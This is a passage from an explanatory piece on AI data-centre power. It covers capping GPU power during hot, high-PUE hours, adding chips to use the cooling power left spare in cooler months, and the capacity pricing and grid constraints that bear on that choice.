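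**Slowing the chips** needs no new equipment. If the PUE rises from 1.20 to 1.30, the computers have to use 7.7% less power to keep the site within its limit. Lu and Xu cite a field test in Phoenix in which a cluster of 256 GPUs cut its power by 25% for three hours at peak demand while meeting its service guarantees. Power caps can slow the chips only slightly, as McDonald and colleagues' experiments showed. Operators can also protect their main training run by slowing smaller jobs first, as happened in Lu and Xu's simulation. A cap on the main run has to apply to all its chips equally, because they work in step. The site's total power falls by a smaller percentage than the computers' power does, because part of the overhead is fixed.

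### Filling the spare winter power

If the chips can slow down in hot hours, a developer can install more of them than the site could run at full speed in a heatwave, and use the power that cooling doesn't need during the rest of the year. The table shows the effect at a 1 GW site, using an invented but plausible year of weather and assuming that computing falls in proportion to power.

| PUE | Hours a year | IT power the site can support | Yearly average if chips fill that limit | Hours the added chips can run |
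|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 360 | 833 MW | 833 MW | 8,760 |
| 1.12 | 2,400 | 893 MW | 890 MW | 8,400 |
| 1.06 | 6,000 | 943 MW | 925 MW | 6,000 |

Going from 833 to 893 MW is an easy choice because the added chips can run for 96% of the year, or all but 360 hours. The next 50 MW can run for just 68% of the year. At Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion per gigawatt for servers and networking, that equipment costs about $1.3 billion and would sit idle nearly a third of the time. A developer with plenty of sites would put those chips elsewhere, but one that can't get more power for several years might install them anyway, especially as slowing every chip slightly loses less computing than switching some off.

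Electricity pricing is one reason to take this approach. Utilities charge large customers for the capacity they reserve as well as the energy they use, so a site that reserves 1 GW all year but draws 900 MW in winter pays for capacity it doesn't use. But the transformers, backup batteries and wiring inside the building have to carry the larger computing load, which raises the construction cost. In regions that heat homes with electricity, the grid may also have the least spare power on winter mornings, and a utility that expected the site to draw 875 MW then may be unable to supply more.
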